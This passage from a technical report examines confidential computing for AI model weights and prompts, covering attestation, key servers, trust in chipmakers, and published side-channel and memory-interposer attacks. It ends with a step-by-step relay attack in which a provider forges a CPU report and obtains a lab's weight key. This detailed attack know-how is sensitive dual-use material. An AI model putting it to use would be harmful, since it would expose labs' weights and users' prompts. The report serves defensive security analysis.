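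5. The key server checks both reports, their certificates and the measurements, and confirms that debugging is off. If anything fails, it refuses the request and records it.
6. The program sends the encrypted data key. The key server decrypts it, encrypts it again with the program's temporary public key and sends it back.
7. The program recovers the data key with its temporary private key, decrypts the weights in the CVM's protected memory and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted path.

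The provider carries every message in this exchange and stores all the files but cannot decrypt them. If it replaced the program's public key with its own, the hash in the signed report would no longer match. If it changed the program to leak the weights, the measurement would change and the key server would not release the key.

The same technique can protect a user's prompts if the user's device checks the attestation and takes the encryption key from the signed report. Gu, Chen and colleagues warn in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) that checking a service's identity and its attestation separately is not enough. An attacker could receive the user's text at a substitute endpoint and forward it to the genuine service, which would answer as usual. The client has to confirm that it is sending the text directly to the environment it verified.

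### Where the key server should be

The key server is as sensitive as the weights. The provider's own key-management service may already support attestation checks, but using it is as risky here as it is for ordinary stored files. A lab that attests every machine but leaves the key with the provider gains little protection from the provider.

The lab can instead run a key server on its own premises or with a different provider. It then has to protect the server, connect it over an outside network and check attestations correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider difficult engineering. If the server checks a signature wrongly, an attacker could get it to release the key to a malicious program. The two companies suggest that a lab with a particularly dangerous model keep the server offline except when a machine needs the key.

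A third option is to run the key server inside the TEE, so that the key never exists outside protected hardware. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. It is hard with current CVMs, though, because some have no protected permanent storage, so an enclave would have to hold the key in memory and never shut down.

CENSUS points to a related trade-off for encrypted disks. A CVM that generates and seals its own key needs no outside connection, but nobody can revoke that key if something later goes wrong. With an external key server, the CVM depends on an outside connection, but the server can refuse future requests.

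### An attempt at a standard

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released a developer preview of the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this kind of key release. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes it as a response to customers who want valuable models on infrastructure they control. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, says the standard "protects the model from the customer".

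The model's builder signs a list of conditions for decryption. A protected workload requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The workload's attestation ties that challenge to the workload's measurement and to a key for receiving the secret. The broker checks the CPU and, where the builder requires it, the GPU. If the conditions change, the builder can withdraw access.

The evidence that this works on real machines comes from OPAQUE, which says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Azure and Google Cloud. Anyone can run the 91 public tests, and all of them pass, but they use synthetic certificates and skip cryptographic verification of the GPU. The public demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary program, with a placeholder key. The tests can catch logic errors, such as a broker that accepts an old challenge, but a builder would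 need to test the hardware separately on the machine it plans to use.

OPAQUE also acknowledges that the broker cannot tell a report signed by a genuine chip from one signed with a key an attacker extracted from a chip. This is a limit of attestation in general, and physical attacks on confidential computing chips have made it a practical concern.

### What a valid report leaves open

A GPU's report does not identify the program that the GPU is running, because NVIDIA's measurements don't cover the tenant's CUDA programs or model. The tenant can only infer these from a CPU report on a CVM whose software will load one particular program. If the CVM allows someone to log in and start another program, both reports could remain unchanged.

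NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so the result applies only to the machine's state when the tenant checked it. To learn the machine's current state, the tenant has to request attestation again, and even then learns only what the CPU and GPU measure.

The report also does not show where the machine is or who has physical access to it. The chip it identifies as genuine could be in a guarded data center or on a workbench beside recording equipment, so the tenant has to find out by other means.

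The hash in a valid report identifies the exact version of the software, but it doesn't show that this version is free of bugs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several places where the program in the CVM could have bugs, such as the code that reads a user's input or the client that contacts the key server. An attacker who exploits one after start-up could read the weights from inside the protected area.

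Old versions of a program are a particular risk because a version that the lab retired over a flaw still has the measurement that the key server once accepted. An attacker could start that version, exploit the flaw and request the key, which is known as a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack. The lab therefore has to remove a version's measurement from its policy as soon as it replaces that version. For NVIDIA's own software, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* states that a revoked driver or VBIOS is no longer usable and that users must switch to another version.

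### Why someone has to inspect the measured software

A measurement is a hash, so it is useful only to someone who knows which software it represents. A lab that builds its own image knows this, but the provider and the lab's users do not. If the lab tells its users only that a machine has passed attestation, they learn that it is running the lab's program, but not whether that program saves their prompts.

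Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want everyone whose secrets depend on the program to be able to audit its source code. The lab could share the code with only the provider, or publish it so that users can inspect it too. Publishing it need not expose the model, because the program is a general-purpose loader that contains no weights or keys and may be the same for many models.

The program that runs could differ from the source code that the lab published, so reading the code is not enough. The strongest solution is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets a bit-for-bit identical program. The provider or a user can then calculate the program's measurement and compare it with the one in the CPU's report. Without a reproducible build, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source code, or a third party can build the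 program and vouch for it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if one party alone controls the build, the others lose their assurance, and that an attacker who compromises the build system could add malicious code before anyone measures the program.

CENSUS tried to reproduce several parts of a confidential virtual machine (CVM) on Google Cloud. It built an Ubuntu system image that matched at least one of the boot measurements exactly, and it rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source, with a hash that matched the version Intel had signed. But it found no way to rebuild the TDX module, so a tenant has to accept that measurement without being able to confirm what code it represents. Google provided a tool for checking the CVM's start-up firmware but not the firmware's source code.

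The GPU is even harder to check. NVIDIA publishes its reference values, and a page on the wiki of the IETF, an internet standards body, explains how anyone can list and download them by driver and VBIOS version. But the firmware is closed, so a match shows only that the GPU is running what NVIDIA released.

### From the provider to the chipmakers

With attestation, the tenant no longer has to trust the provider not to look at its workload. It must still trust the CPU maker and NVIDIA to design sound hardware, protect their signing keys and sign only good firmware.

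The tenant must still trust Intel and NVIDIA, because each could in principle falsify attestation evidence. CENSUS points out that Intel can derive the private key behind each processor's certificate, so it could alter an attestation report and sign it again. The certificate chain would still look valid, and the tenant could not detect the change by checking signatures. CENSUS considers this unlikely, since Intel would have to act maliciously. NVIDIA says that a GPU's identity key never leaves the chip, but the company also controls the root of the GPU's certificate chain, so it could in principle certify a key that belongs to no real GPU.

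If the provider runs the verification service, it can issue a passing verdict for any machine, so a tenant that relies on that verdict alone must still trust the provider, however good the hardware is. Relying on another company's service likewise means trusting that company. CENSUS warns that anyone who accepts the token from Intel's service without comparing it with the original report is trusting the service, not the hardware, and it found and reported a bug in that service during its tests. For the CPU, a tenant can avoid this dependence by checking the report itself, using certificates and revocation lists that Intel publishes.

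Some providers also design the protection themselves. In Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which protect programs on the CPU, a program requests its attestation from Amazon's own hypervisor, so the company that owns the machine also produces the evidence about it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an outside firm has reviewed Amazon's claim that its operators have no access, which gives tenants some independent evidence. But that review is evidence about Amazon's design, whereas an Intel or NVIDIA report comes from a company that does not run the machine.

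Relying on chipmakers has an advantage over relying on the provider, because NVIDIA and Intel do not usually have administrators on the tenant's machine and would need someone else's help to use their power against a particular tenant. A provider, by contrast, can copy an ordinary VM's memory without anyone's help.

### If a chipmaker signs bad firmware

A chipmaker could accidentally undermine the protection. For example, NVIDIA might release a VBIOS with a flaw that lets the host read the GPU's protected memory. NVIDIA generates the reference values as part of the same build, so the flawed firmware matches them and passes attestation. The tenant's key server then releases the key, and the host can take the weights. Once someone reports the flaw, NVIDIA can revoke the version and tenants can block it, but neither step recovers weights that have already leaked.

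Someone could also plant a flaw deliberately. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this among the risks, describing an attacker who changes the code at the vendor or tampers with hardware before it reaches the data center. A government order to the chipmaker could have the same technical effect, but the chipmaker might be forbidden to warn its customers or revoke the flawed version.

Theft of the signing keys would be similarly serious. Tyson, in *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*, describes criminals signing malware with a certificate that NVIDIA had lost. The case shows that a chipmaker can lose control of a signing key, and that revoking a certificate can risk blocking older, legitimate drivers. It does not show that anyone could forge an attestation, because the certificate was for Windows software, not GPU firmware.

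Tenants have some defences against malicious firmware. The firmware for the GPU's system processor comes with the driver, which the tenant chooses and includes in its own CVM image, so the provider cannot replace it undetected if the CPU's report covers the driver files. The VBIOS is more exposed because it is stored on the card, where the provider can install a different version. A tenant can keep its own copies of the reference files and accept only versions that have been in public use for some time. A version made for one target would then fail the check. This precaution would delay security updates, and it would not help against a flaw hidden in firmware that everyone uses or a chipmaker that forged the report.

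To attack one tenant, the chipmaker would usually need help from the provider or from an intruder who controls the host. This is a good reason to separate the two roles, since two independent companies are less likely to conspire than one is to misbehave. Separation offers less protection against a government with authority over both companies. NVIDIA, Intel, AMD, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all American, so the US government could in principle order a chipmaker to sign malicious firmware and a provider to install it.

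## What can a provider learn or break using software alone?

A passing attestation report shows that the chips are genuine and that the software is the version the tenant expects. The provider's hypervisor still runs underneath that software. It schedules the confidential virtual machine's (CVM's) processor time, assigns its memory, and relays everything the CVM sends and receives. An administrator can use these functions to watch a CVM, and sometimes to disturb it, without opening the server.

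Even a small leak can expose the weights of a tenant that uses key release, because the provider already stores the encrypted weight files and lacks only the 256-bit key. Leaking those 32 bytes would be enough to decrypt Kimi's weights, whereas copying the weights themselves out of a protected machine would mean leaking 595 gigabytes.

### What the traffic to the GPU gives away

Gu and colleagues graded their six routes between the CVM and the GPU partly by reading the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile provider would. NVIDIA's software encrypted or signed the contents on the five routes they could judge, but left some of the surrounding information readable.

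| Route | Contents | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's system processor | Encrypted | Queue positions, sequence numbers and message lengths; changing the positions could reorder, repeat or skip commands |
| Small memory transfers by the system processor | Encrypted | How long each transfer takes, which hints at its size |
| Reports of memory errors | Encrypted | A pointer that moves with each new error |
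| Moving data between main memory and GPU memory | Encrypted, apart from signed setup commands | Queue positions and completion signals during setup |
| Wiping GPU memory | Signed but readable | The wipe commands, and completion signals that the host could alter |
| CUDA (weights, users' data and GPU programs) | Unknown | Unknown |

The command route leaks the most. The driver encrypts each command but adds a readable header that includes the number of pieces the command fills. Gu and colleagues used NVIDIA's development kit to decode 1,588 types of command, and found that when a command fills more than one piece, this number identifies its type with high accuracy. A host that changed the queue positions might also make the system processor take commands in the wrong order. The researchers call this a possible partial loss of integrity, but describe no experiment in which it altered a model's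 answers.

To test the timing leak, researchers recorded 4,394 transfers between the driver and the system processor over the life of one CVM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. This leak does not affect the weights, because they travel by the CUDA route, in pieces more than a hundred times larger than 4,096 bytes.

NVIDIA may find a weakness in memory wiping harder to remove. The secure processor cannot encrypt, so the signal it sends when a wipe finishes crosses shared memory unprotected. A forged signal might lead the driver to treat memory as clean too early, though that memory would still be behind the GPU's firewall.

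None of these leaks exposes model weights or prompt text. A provider could learn that the driver is busy, that a program has freed some memory or hit an error, and perhaps which management commands the driver is sending. It might guess from this when a tenant loads or replaces a model. A provider can learn far more from an unprotected GPU. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes an earlier attack, Hermes, that rebuilt neural networks without loss from recorded PCIe traffic. CC mode encrypts that traffic, which Gu and colleagues expect to make such reconstruction harder.

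CUDA is the exception, because the researchers could not tell whether it leaves similar headers and signals readable. If it does, those headers and signals would describe the model's own work. For example, the number and size of the programs the GPU runs for each word of an answer could hint at how many layers the model has.

### What a host can see without attacking anything

Encryption hardly changes the size of a file, so the provider knows roughly how big the model is. Kimi's trillion weights, for example, take up a little under 5 bits each. A provider that guessed this format could estimate the number of weights from the size of the encrypted file.

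The provider also carries each user's encrypted request and reply, and can record their timing and length. Language models write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so longer answers take longer. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) lists side-channel leaks from this step-by-step generation among six open problems for confidential computing. A tenant can reveal less by padding messages to a fixed size or delaying them, but this slows the service somewhat.

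Timing alone can reveal information about a model's answers. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a language model on one GPU and an attacker's program on another GPU in the same machine. The two GPUs had no direct link, but both used main memory through the same memory controller. The attacker timed its own reads, which slowed down whenever the model's GPU was writing to main memory. The length of each slowdown gave an estimate of the answer's length, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but revealed none of its words. For models that refuse briefly and answer at length, the attacker could also tell whether the model had refused. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on refusals and on answers, reached 95.5%.

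The attack worked on models that constantly move data out to main memory, but a production system with short bursts of traffic leaked too little to detect. The full attack also failed on about a third of fresh runs, because the attacker could not separate one request from the next. Putting the tenants on separate memory controllers nearly eliminated the signal.

Song and colleagues tested the channel between processes, containers and user accounts, but they don't list confidential VMs or CC mode. CC mode might weaken the signal, because the slowdown grew with the amount of distinct memory the model's GPU touched, up to about 24 mebibytes, and in Asad and Grunseid's tests of CC mode, data passed through a staging buffer of only about half a megabyte. The provider has little use for this channel anyway, since the host can watch the encrypted transfers directly.

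Two cooperating programs on different GPUs also used the same slowdown to exchange data at 20 bits per second with almost no errors. At that rate, Kimi's weights would take about 7,500 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take 13 seconds. The sender would have to be a malicious program already running beside the model, which is another reason to inspect the software that attestation measures.

### Breaking into the CVM

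A provider that gets inside the CVM can take the GPU driver's keys, the users' text and the model weights directly instead of inferring them. Gu and colleagues cite twelve publications since 2022 on security flaws in CVMs, eight on AMD's SEV-SNP and four on Intel's TDX.

One of the most powerful recent attacks is StackWarp, which targets AMD processors. A program keeps temporary values on a stack, along with the addresses it should return to when subroutines end, and the processor tracks the top of the stack with a pointer. Many server processors run two threads at once on each core, and the host can choose what runs beside a CVM. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues found in *StackWarp* (2026) that software on one thread could shift the stack pointer of a CVM on the other. The CVM then uses the wrong values or jumps to the wrong place in its own program, although the host never sees decrypted memory.

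The researchers used this to recover an RSA private key from a single faulty signature, bypass the password check in OpenSSH, a remote-login program, and gain administrator rights. They also ran their own code in the CVM's kernel, the core of its operating system. None of these demonstrations involved a GPU, but code in the kernel could read the driver's keys and the weights.

According to CISPA, the German research centre that discovered the flaw, it affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AMD released fixes in July and October 2025, some months before the researchers published. The fixes update the processor's microcode, its built-in low-level instructions. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the minimum microcode levels for patched machines, so a tenant's key server can refuse to release a key to a machine that reports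 an older level.

StackWarp follows CacheWarp, an attack from the same centre that reverted selected parts of a CVM's state to earlier values. According to a history of the field on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, CacheWarp was the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering.

In a single-stepping attack, the host interrupts a CVM after every instruction. The host can then measure what each instruction did, which can expose leaks that would otherwise be too faint to use. After researchers showed that Intel's TDX was vulnerable, Intel added a defence in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module that stopped all the known attacks of this kind. *TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke et al., 2025) then described a flaw in the defence. The researchers used their own CVM to work out the defence's internal state, which let them predict its behaviour. They could then single-step with more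 than 99.99% accuracy, which is better than attackers could manage without the defence.

Companies also look for such flaws themselves. Reviews by Google and Intel, and by Microsoft and Intel, found vulnerabilities in versions 1.0 and 1.5 of TDX. In a later review of version 1.5, Google used language models to help search for more vulnerabilities because the models had improved so much since its previous review, and attackers can use them in the same way.

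Gu and colleagues point out that attacks on the GPU itself typically assume an attacker who already shares the victim's access to it, so a provider would have to break into the CVM first. In 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto took over a computer by flipping bits in its GPU's memory, a technique known as Rowhammer, but according to CyberInsider they did this on a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, not the HBM used in data-center accelerators.

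A flaw in the GPU's firmware would be more serious, because GPU memory holds the weights unencrypted. Jain and colleagues propose scattering and shuffling the weights in that memory to make a stolen raw copy harder to reassemble. They exclude attackers who control the hypervisor, so the method would probably do little to stop a determined provider.

### Recovering prompts from memory accesses

A host can sometimes learn what a user typed without breaking into the CVM or decrypting anything. Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens and looks up each token's number in a table. The tokenizer usually runs on the CPU, even when the model runs on a GPU. Each token has its own entry in the table, so anyone who knows which entries the tokenizer read, and in what order, can reconstruct the text.

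*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) showed that on Intel's TDX, a host can observe which parts of its memory a confidential virtual machine (CVM) uses. The host manages the CVM's memory, so it can temporarily block a 4,096-byte page and be notified when the CVM next needs it. The host also shares the processor's caches with the CVM, and small timing differences reveal which 64-byte piece of the page the CVM used.

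The researchers ran small versions of two open models, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3, in a CVM and recorded how it processed 500 one-sentence questions. They then used a commercial language model to clean up the results. The recovered text was on average 91.5% similar to the original for Llama and 94.2% for Gemma, based on how many characters would have to change to make the two match. Of the 500 questions, they recovered 287 perfectly with Llama and 316 with Gemma.

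The researchers also tested the attack on 500 invented customer profiles, this time without the clean-up. They obtained the full credit card details (number, expiry date and security code) in 79.2% of cases with Llama and 93.6% with Gemma. Preparing the attack took about six hours for Llama, during which the attacker had to be able to send prompts to the model. A provider could do that by signing up as a customer. After that, the attack needed only a single pass over each prompt, and the researchers think a user would barely notice the delay.

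These tests ran the whole model on the CPU, in a CVM with one processor core. A GPU in CC mode would not prevent the leak, because the tokenizer would still run on the CPU. The leak might be harder to exploit in a service that handles many prompts at once.

The attack targets prompts, and the researchers say it could be adapted to the model's answers. It could threaten the weights only by exposing the key that decrypts them. In a separate test, the same tools recovered a secret key from a version of AES encryption that uses lookup tables. Most current encryption software avoids these tables by using instructions built into the processor, but a lab that decrypted its weights with a table-based library could lose them this way.

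Neither chipmaker treated this as a flaw to patch. Intel's April notice, *TDXRay* (2026), states that software inside the CVM can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance on side channels. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026), published in May, classes the techniques as already known and outside SEV-SNP's threat model. The issue is also relevant to AMD's customers, because Hornetz and colleagues mention parallel research, SNPeek, on similar leaks in SEV-SNP.

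The defence is to make every lookup touch memory in a pattern that does not depend on the token. When Hornetz and colleagues tried this, each lookup became between 53 and 369 times slower but still took only microseconds, far less than the model needs to answer a short question. The design in *OTRO* (2026) also hides the tokenizer's memory accesses. A lab that wants to protect its users from the provider therefore has to replace its ordinary tokenizer, which most developers would never think of as a security risk.

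### When the same data always looks the same

Memory encryption can itself leak information. On AMD's processors, the same data written to the same address with the same key produces the same encrypted result, or ciphertext. A host that can read the ciphertext cannot decrypt it, but it can see when a value changes and when it returns to an earlier value, a leak known as a ciphertext side channel. For example, if a program stores a yes-or-no answer at a fixed address, the host sees two ciphertexts there and may be able to work out which one means yes by comparing them with what the program does next.

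In 2024, an attack called HyperTheft used such channels to extract a model's weights, according to Unmitigated Risk. Unlike most of the attacks here, it reached the weights directly, without first stealing a key or taking control of the CVM.

Intel designed TDX to stop the host's software from comparing ciphertext from a confidential VM's private memory. When the host tries to read that memory, the memory controller returns a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. This does not protect against someone who records the memory traffic with hardware.

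AMD's protection is less reassuring. Gu and colleagues cite Heracles, a 2025 attack on SEV-SNP that relies on attacker-chosen data. According to Hornetz and colleagues, Intel's fixed pattern also defends against this type of attack. A tenant renting an AMD machine should check whether the host can still read ciphertext on that processor.

Moving the model to a GPU in CC mode removes much of what a provider could attack. The host cannot read GPU memory, even in encrypted form, and the copy engines use message counters, so the same block sent twice produces different ciphertexts. But the weights, prompts and keys all pass through the CVM's own memory, which remains exposed.

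### Which leaks a patch can close

| Attack | What the provider could obtain | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Readable headers and timing in CC mode | Activity | NVIDIA updates its driver and firmware, and possibly its hardware |
| Timing between GPUs | Activity, including the length of answers and some refusals | The provider separates tenants, or the tenant evens out its memory use |
| TDXRay | Prompts, and keys if the encryption software is unsuitable | The tenant rewrites its tokenizer and uses safer encryption |
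| TDXploit | A detailed record of a program's steps, which can help other attacks | Intel updates the TDX module |
| StackWarp | Control of the CVM, and with it prompts, keys and weights | AMD's microcode update |
| HyperTheft | Weights | The processor hides its ciphertext |

StackWarp and TDXploit exploit bugs that the chipmaker can fix, but the provider has to install the fix. A tenant that does not enforce its own minimum version depends on the chipmaker to reject outdated machines, and the chipmaker can take a long time to do so. Unmitigated Risk notes that in 2022, researchers found that machines with known flaws in Intel's older SGX technology still passed as trusted months after the flaws became public.

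Attackers can also exploit the update process. In February 2025, Google researchers disclosed that AMD's processors checked microcode signatures with an insecure hash, so someone could load malicious microcode on a machine running SEV-SNP.

TDXRay is different because it relies on the host doing things it is supposed to do. Cloud providers need to move memory around, and giving every CVM its own caches would be expensive. Unmitigated Risk argues that leaks of this sort are structural, since CVMs share hardware with the software they are meant to keep out. Hornetz and colleagues suggest letting a tenant forbid the host from blocking a CVM's pages if the CVM never needs to move, and changing the caches so that the host's accesses no longer interfere with the CVM's. The cache change would require new processors. Until then, developers have to write software whose memory accesses reveal nothing,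 which is difficult for a whole operating system that includes other people's programs.

Some of the leaks around NVIDIA's GPUs are easier to fix than others. Gu and colleagues, who reported their findings to NVIDIA, recommend encrypting the headers and making transfers take the same time regardless of size. NVIDIA could probably do both in software. It has already added a separate key that could encrypt the wipe commands, but the driver was not yet using it when the researchers looked. The completion signals are harder to fix because they come from the secure processor, which cannot encrypt anything on the H100.

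## What can a provider do with physical access to the server?

Intel's TDX and the newest AMD processors prevent the host's software from reading a CVM's encrypted memory, but they cannot stop a device fitted to the memory modules from recording the same encrypted data as it moves to and from the processor. An outside hacker would have to break into the data center to install one. The provider could do it more easily because it owns the building and the servers, employs the technicians who replace broken parts, and can take a machine out of service whenever it likes.

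The provider also controls the host, which the most far-reaching physical attack so far requires. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recorded a server's memory traffic while using its operating system to control when the protected program ran. The provider can do both, whereas a burglar would not control the operating system and a remote intruder could not attach the recording device.

A GPU server has several places where someone could try to intercept data:

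| Place | What passes through it | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, between CPU and GPU | Weights, prompts and answers | Encryption with message counters; NVIDIA claims to withstand recording here |
| Main memory | Everything in the CVM, including the GPU driver's keys | Encryption without counters; Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks |
| NVLink, between GPUs | Data that the GPUs share while computing | None on the H100, encryption on Blackwell |
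| Inside the GPU's package | Weights, prompts and answers | No encryption; NVIDIA excludes attacks on the package |

Main memory is the weak point for a GPU workload. NVIDIA designed CC mode to protect against a device that records traffic on the PCIe link. But the driver that holds the keys for that link runs in a CVM, and the CPU makers do not claim to protect a CVM's memory against the same kind of device.

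### Three writes to the same address

Intel's server processors encrypt memory with a method called AES-XTS. For each 16-byte block of data *P*, the processor computes the ciphertext *C* as

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where E is AES encryption with a secret key, ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit, and T is a value that the processor calculates from the block's address. The result depends on the key, the address and the data, and on nothing else. This makes the encryption deterministic: the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

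Suppose a program writes 0, then 1, then 0 again to one address. The table shows what a recording device would capture, using invented, shortened ciphertexts. The last column shows a method that also mixes in a counter, which goes up with every write.

| Write | Data | Deterministic encryption | Encryption with a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 7C1E | 7C1E |
| Second | 1 | B940 | B940 |
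| Third | 0 | 7C1E | 52D8 |

If a program writes three values to the same memory address and the third equals the first, deterministic encryption produces the same ciphertext for both, so an attacker can see that they match. An attacker who knows that the program always writes 0 first can then infer that the third value is also 0. The attacker can also trigger writes of known values, record the ciphertext of each in a dictionary for that address, and use it to look up later values without the key.

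A dictionary works only when the data has few possible values. It would be useless against the weights, since a 16-byte block holds at least 25 of Kimi's weights and the possible combinations are far too many to list. It would also be useless against a random 256-bit key stored in memory. But it can reveal a key that a program handles in small pieces, because each piece has only a few possible values.

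An attacker who can also change memory could put B940 back after the third write. The processor would decrypt it correctly to 1, and the program would continue with an outdated value. A processor that kept a counter and an authentication tag for each block would detect this.

Intel's earlier SGX, which protects a single program (an enclave) rather than a whole VM, had stronger memory encryption on PC processors but supported at most 512 megabytes of protected memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up the stronger encryption to protect up to a terabyte on servers. Storing an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte tag for every 64-byte block would take another 250 gigabytes per terabyte of data, and the processor would have to fetch and check them as it worked. AMD's SEV-SNP, which also has to encrypt entire VMs, makes the same compromise.

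The PCIe link doesn't have this problem because its messages arrive in order, so the CVM and the GPU can each store just one counter per key. A program can read memory in any order, so each block of memory would need its own counter.

### Battering RAM and WireTap

Researchers published three attacks on this kind of encryption in autumn 2025. All three used a memory interposer, a device fitted between a memory module and the motherboard.

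| Attack | Memory | What the interposer did | Processors | What the researchers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirected memory addresses | Intel third-generation Xeon (SGX), AMD (SEV-SNP) | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory; a way around AMD's earlier fix |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Recorded traffic | Intel third-generation Xeon (SGX) | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Recorded traffic | Intel fifth-generation Xeon (SGX and TDX), AMD Zen 5 (SEV-SNP) | Intel's certification key for a machine; other secret keys from an SGX enclave and an AMD CVM |

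Battering RAM followed BadRAM, an attack the same research group disclosed in late 2024. According to SecurityWeek, BadRAM broke AMD's protections with $10 worth of equipment. Both attacks rely on aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same place in memory. The processor uses the address to determine whether the host may access a piece of memory, so the host can reach the CVM's encrypted data through a second, unprotected address without breaking the processor's rules.

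Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM by checking for memory aliases when the machine starts, but Battering RAM creates its alias after that check, while the machine is running. KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers led the work, says the module costs less than 50 euros. On Intel processors, the attack let the researchers read and write any SGX-protected memory. Intel acknowledges this and accepts that it could also expose attestation keys.

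In the WireTap attack, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University recorded the encrypted traffic without changing anything in memory. They built a dictionary of the kind described above and used it to recover the key with which the machine signs its SGX attestation reports. This takes 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The article names Phala and Secret, two blockchain networks that run confidential programs on their members' computers, as possible victims of a stolen key.

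Neither attack showed that a tenant's GPU workload was at risk on a current Intel server. Both worked only on older DDR4 memory, and on Intel both targeted SGX, whereas a confidential GPU needs a confidential VM. The DGX H100 uses DDR5 memory with its two fourth-generation Xeon CPUs.

### TEE.fail

At the end of October 2025, the WireTap group extended its method to DDR5 memory. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, using second-hand equipment, and argue that a hobbyist could do the same. An earlier team had put the cost of recording server memory at about $170,000. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6 as affected, so the attack works on the processors in current GPU servers.

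The main target was the provisioning certification key, which is unique to each machine and certified by Intel. The quoting enclave, a small Intel program, signs each report with an attestation key, and another Intel program, the provisioning certification enclave, vouches for that key with the provisioning certification key. Every SGX and TDX report from the machine therefore depends on it.

The enclave signs with a standard method called ECDSA, which needs a fresh secret number *k* for every signature. In simplified form, with all arithmetic done modulo a large fixed number, part of the signature is

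s = (z + r·d) / k

Here *z* is a hash of the message, *d* is the private key, and *r* is the other part of the signature. Anyone who sees the signature and message knows *s*, *r* and *z*. Someone who also learns *k* can rearrange the equation to get the private key:

d = (s·k − z) / r

One leaked *k* is therefore enough to recover the signing key. The signing program processes *k* a few bits at a time, looking up a prepared value for each piece in a small table. With four-bit pieces, for example, the table would have 16 entries and a 256-bit *k* would need 64 lookups. The values pass through memory encrypted, but because the encryption is deterministic, the researchers could match each one with its table entry, read off that piece of *k* and assemble the whole number from a single signing operation.

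The machine that Chuang and colleagues attacked was fully updated and had Intel's best attestation status, "UpToDate", so a key server that requires the latest firmware would have accepted it. With the stolen key, they could certify an attestation key they had created themselves, and then sign any SGX or TDX report they wanted, on any computer.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted private signing keys from OpenSSL's ECDSA code running inside a CVM. These processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from comparing encrypted memory but cannot hide the ciphertext from an interposer. The ECDSA code was "constant-time", meaning that its running time and memory accesses should reveal nothing about the key. Constant-time programming also defends against TDXRay, but it gives no protection when the attacker can recognise values from their ciphertext.

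These were a tenant's keys, so on AMD the attack did not show that anyone could forge the chip's attestation reports. The attack could still be enough for a provider to impersonate a particular service. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the team as saying that nobody had previously extracted keys from TDX, or from SEV-SNP with ciphertext hiding.

Chuang and colleagues also extracted a private key directly from an enclave on the Secret network and used it to obtain the network's master key. They avoided attacking the attestation programs this time to show that Intel could not solve the problem just by protecting those programs better.

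### A genuine GPU report from another machine

TEE.fail used a relay attack, without breaking NVIDIA's GPU. The attack presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as the attacker's own. This worked because the GPU's report proves that a real GPU in CC mode answered the verifier's challenge but does not identify the CVM using the GPU.

The CPU's report normally links the GPU to the confidential virtual machine (CVM). It identifies the software in the CVM, and that software checks the attached GPU. A provider that can forge the CPU's report can make it list trusted software that isn't running.

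Take the lab whose key server releases the key to its weights only after checking both reports. The provider would go about it like this:

1. It starts the lab's service on an ordinary machine, with no CVM and with CC mode off.
2. It receives the key server's challenge and signs a false CPU report containing the challenge, the measurements that the lab expects, and a hash of a public key that the provider created.
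3. It passes the challenge to a real GPU in CC mode somewhere else and forwards that GPU's genuine report.
4. The key server finds valid signatures, correct measurements and a fresh challenge in both reports. It encrypts the data key with the provider's public key and sends it.
5. The provider decrypts the data key, then uses it on the weight files that are already in its storage.

The provider now has the complete model, and it can keep the copy after the lab has left and destroyed its own key.

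Users are exposed as well. If a user's device checked the service's attestation and encrypted a question with the key in the report, the provider could decrypt the question, pass it to the model and read the reply. It could also change the reply or answer with a cheaper model. The provider would therefore regain two of its three powers, reading and altering, while the tenant's checks continued to pass.

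Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the deception on two real applications, though not on a lab's secret model. Both applications use dstack, Phala's software kit for running ordinary programs in TDX CVMs. One hosts Jupyter notebooks, which mix text with runnable code, and the other is a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while the work ran with no protection from a trusted execution environment (TEE). A lab's key server might run additional checks, but the signatures alone would give it no reason to refuse to release the key.

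### What the chipmakers exclude

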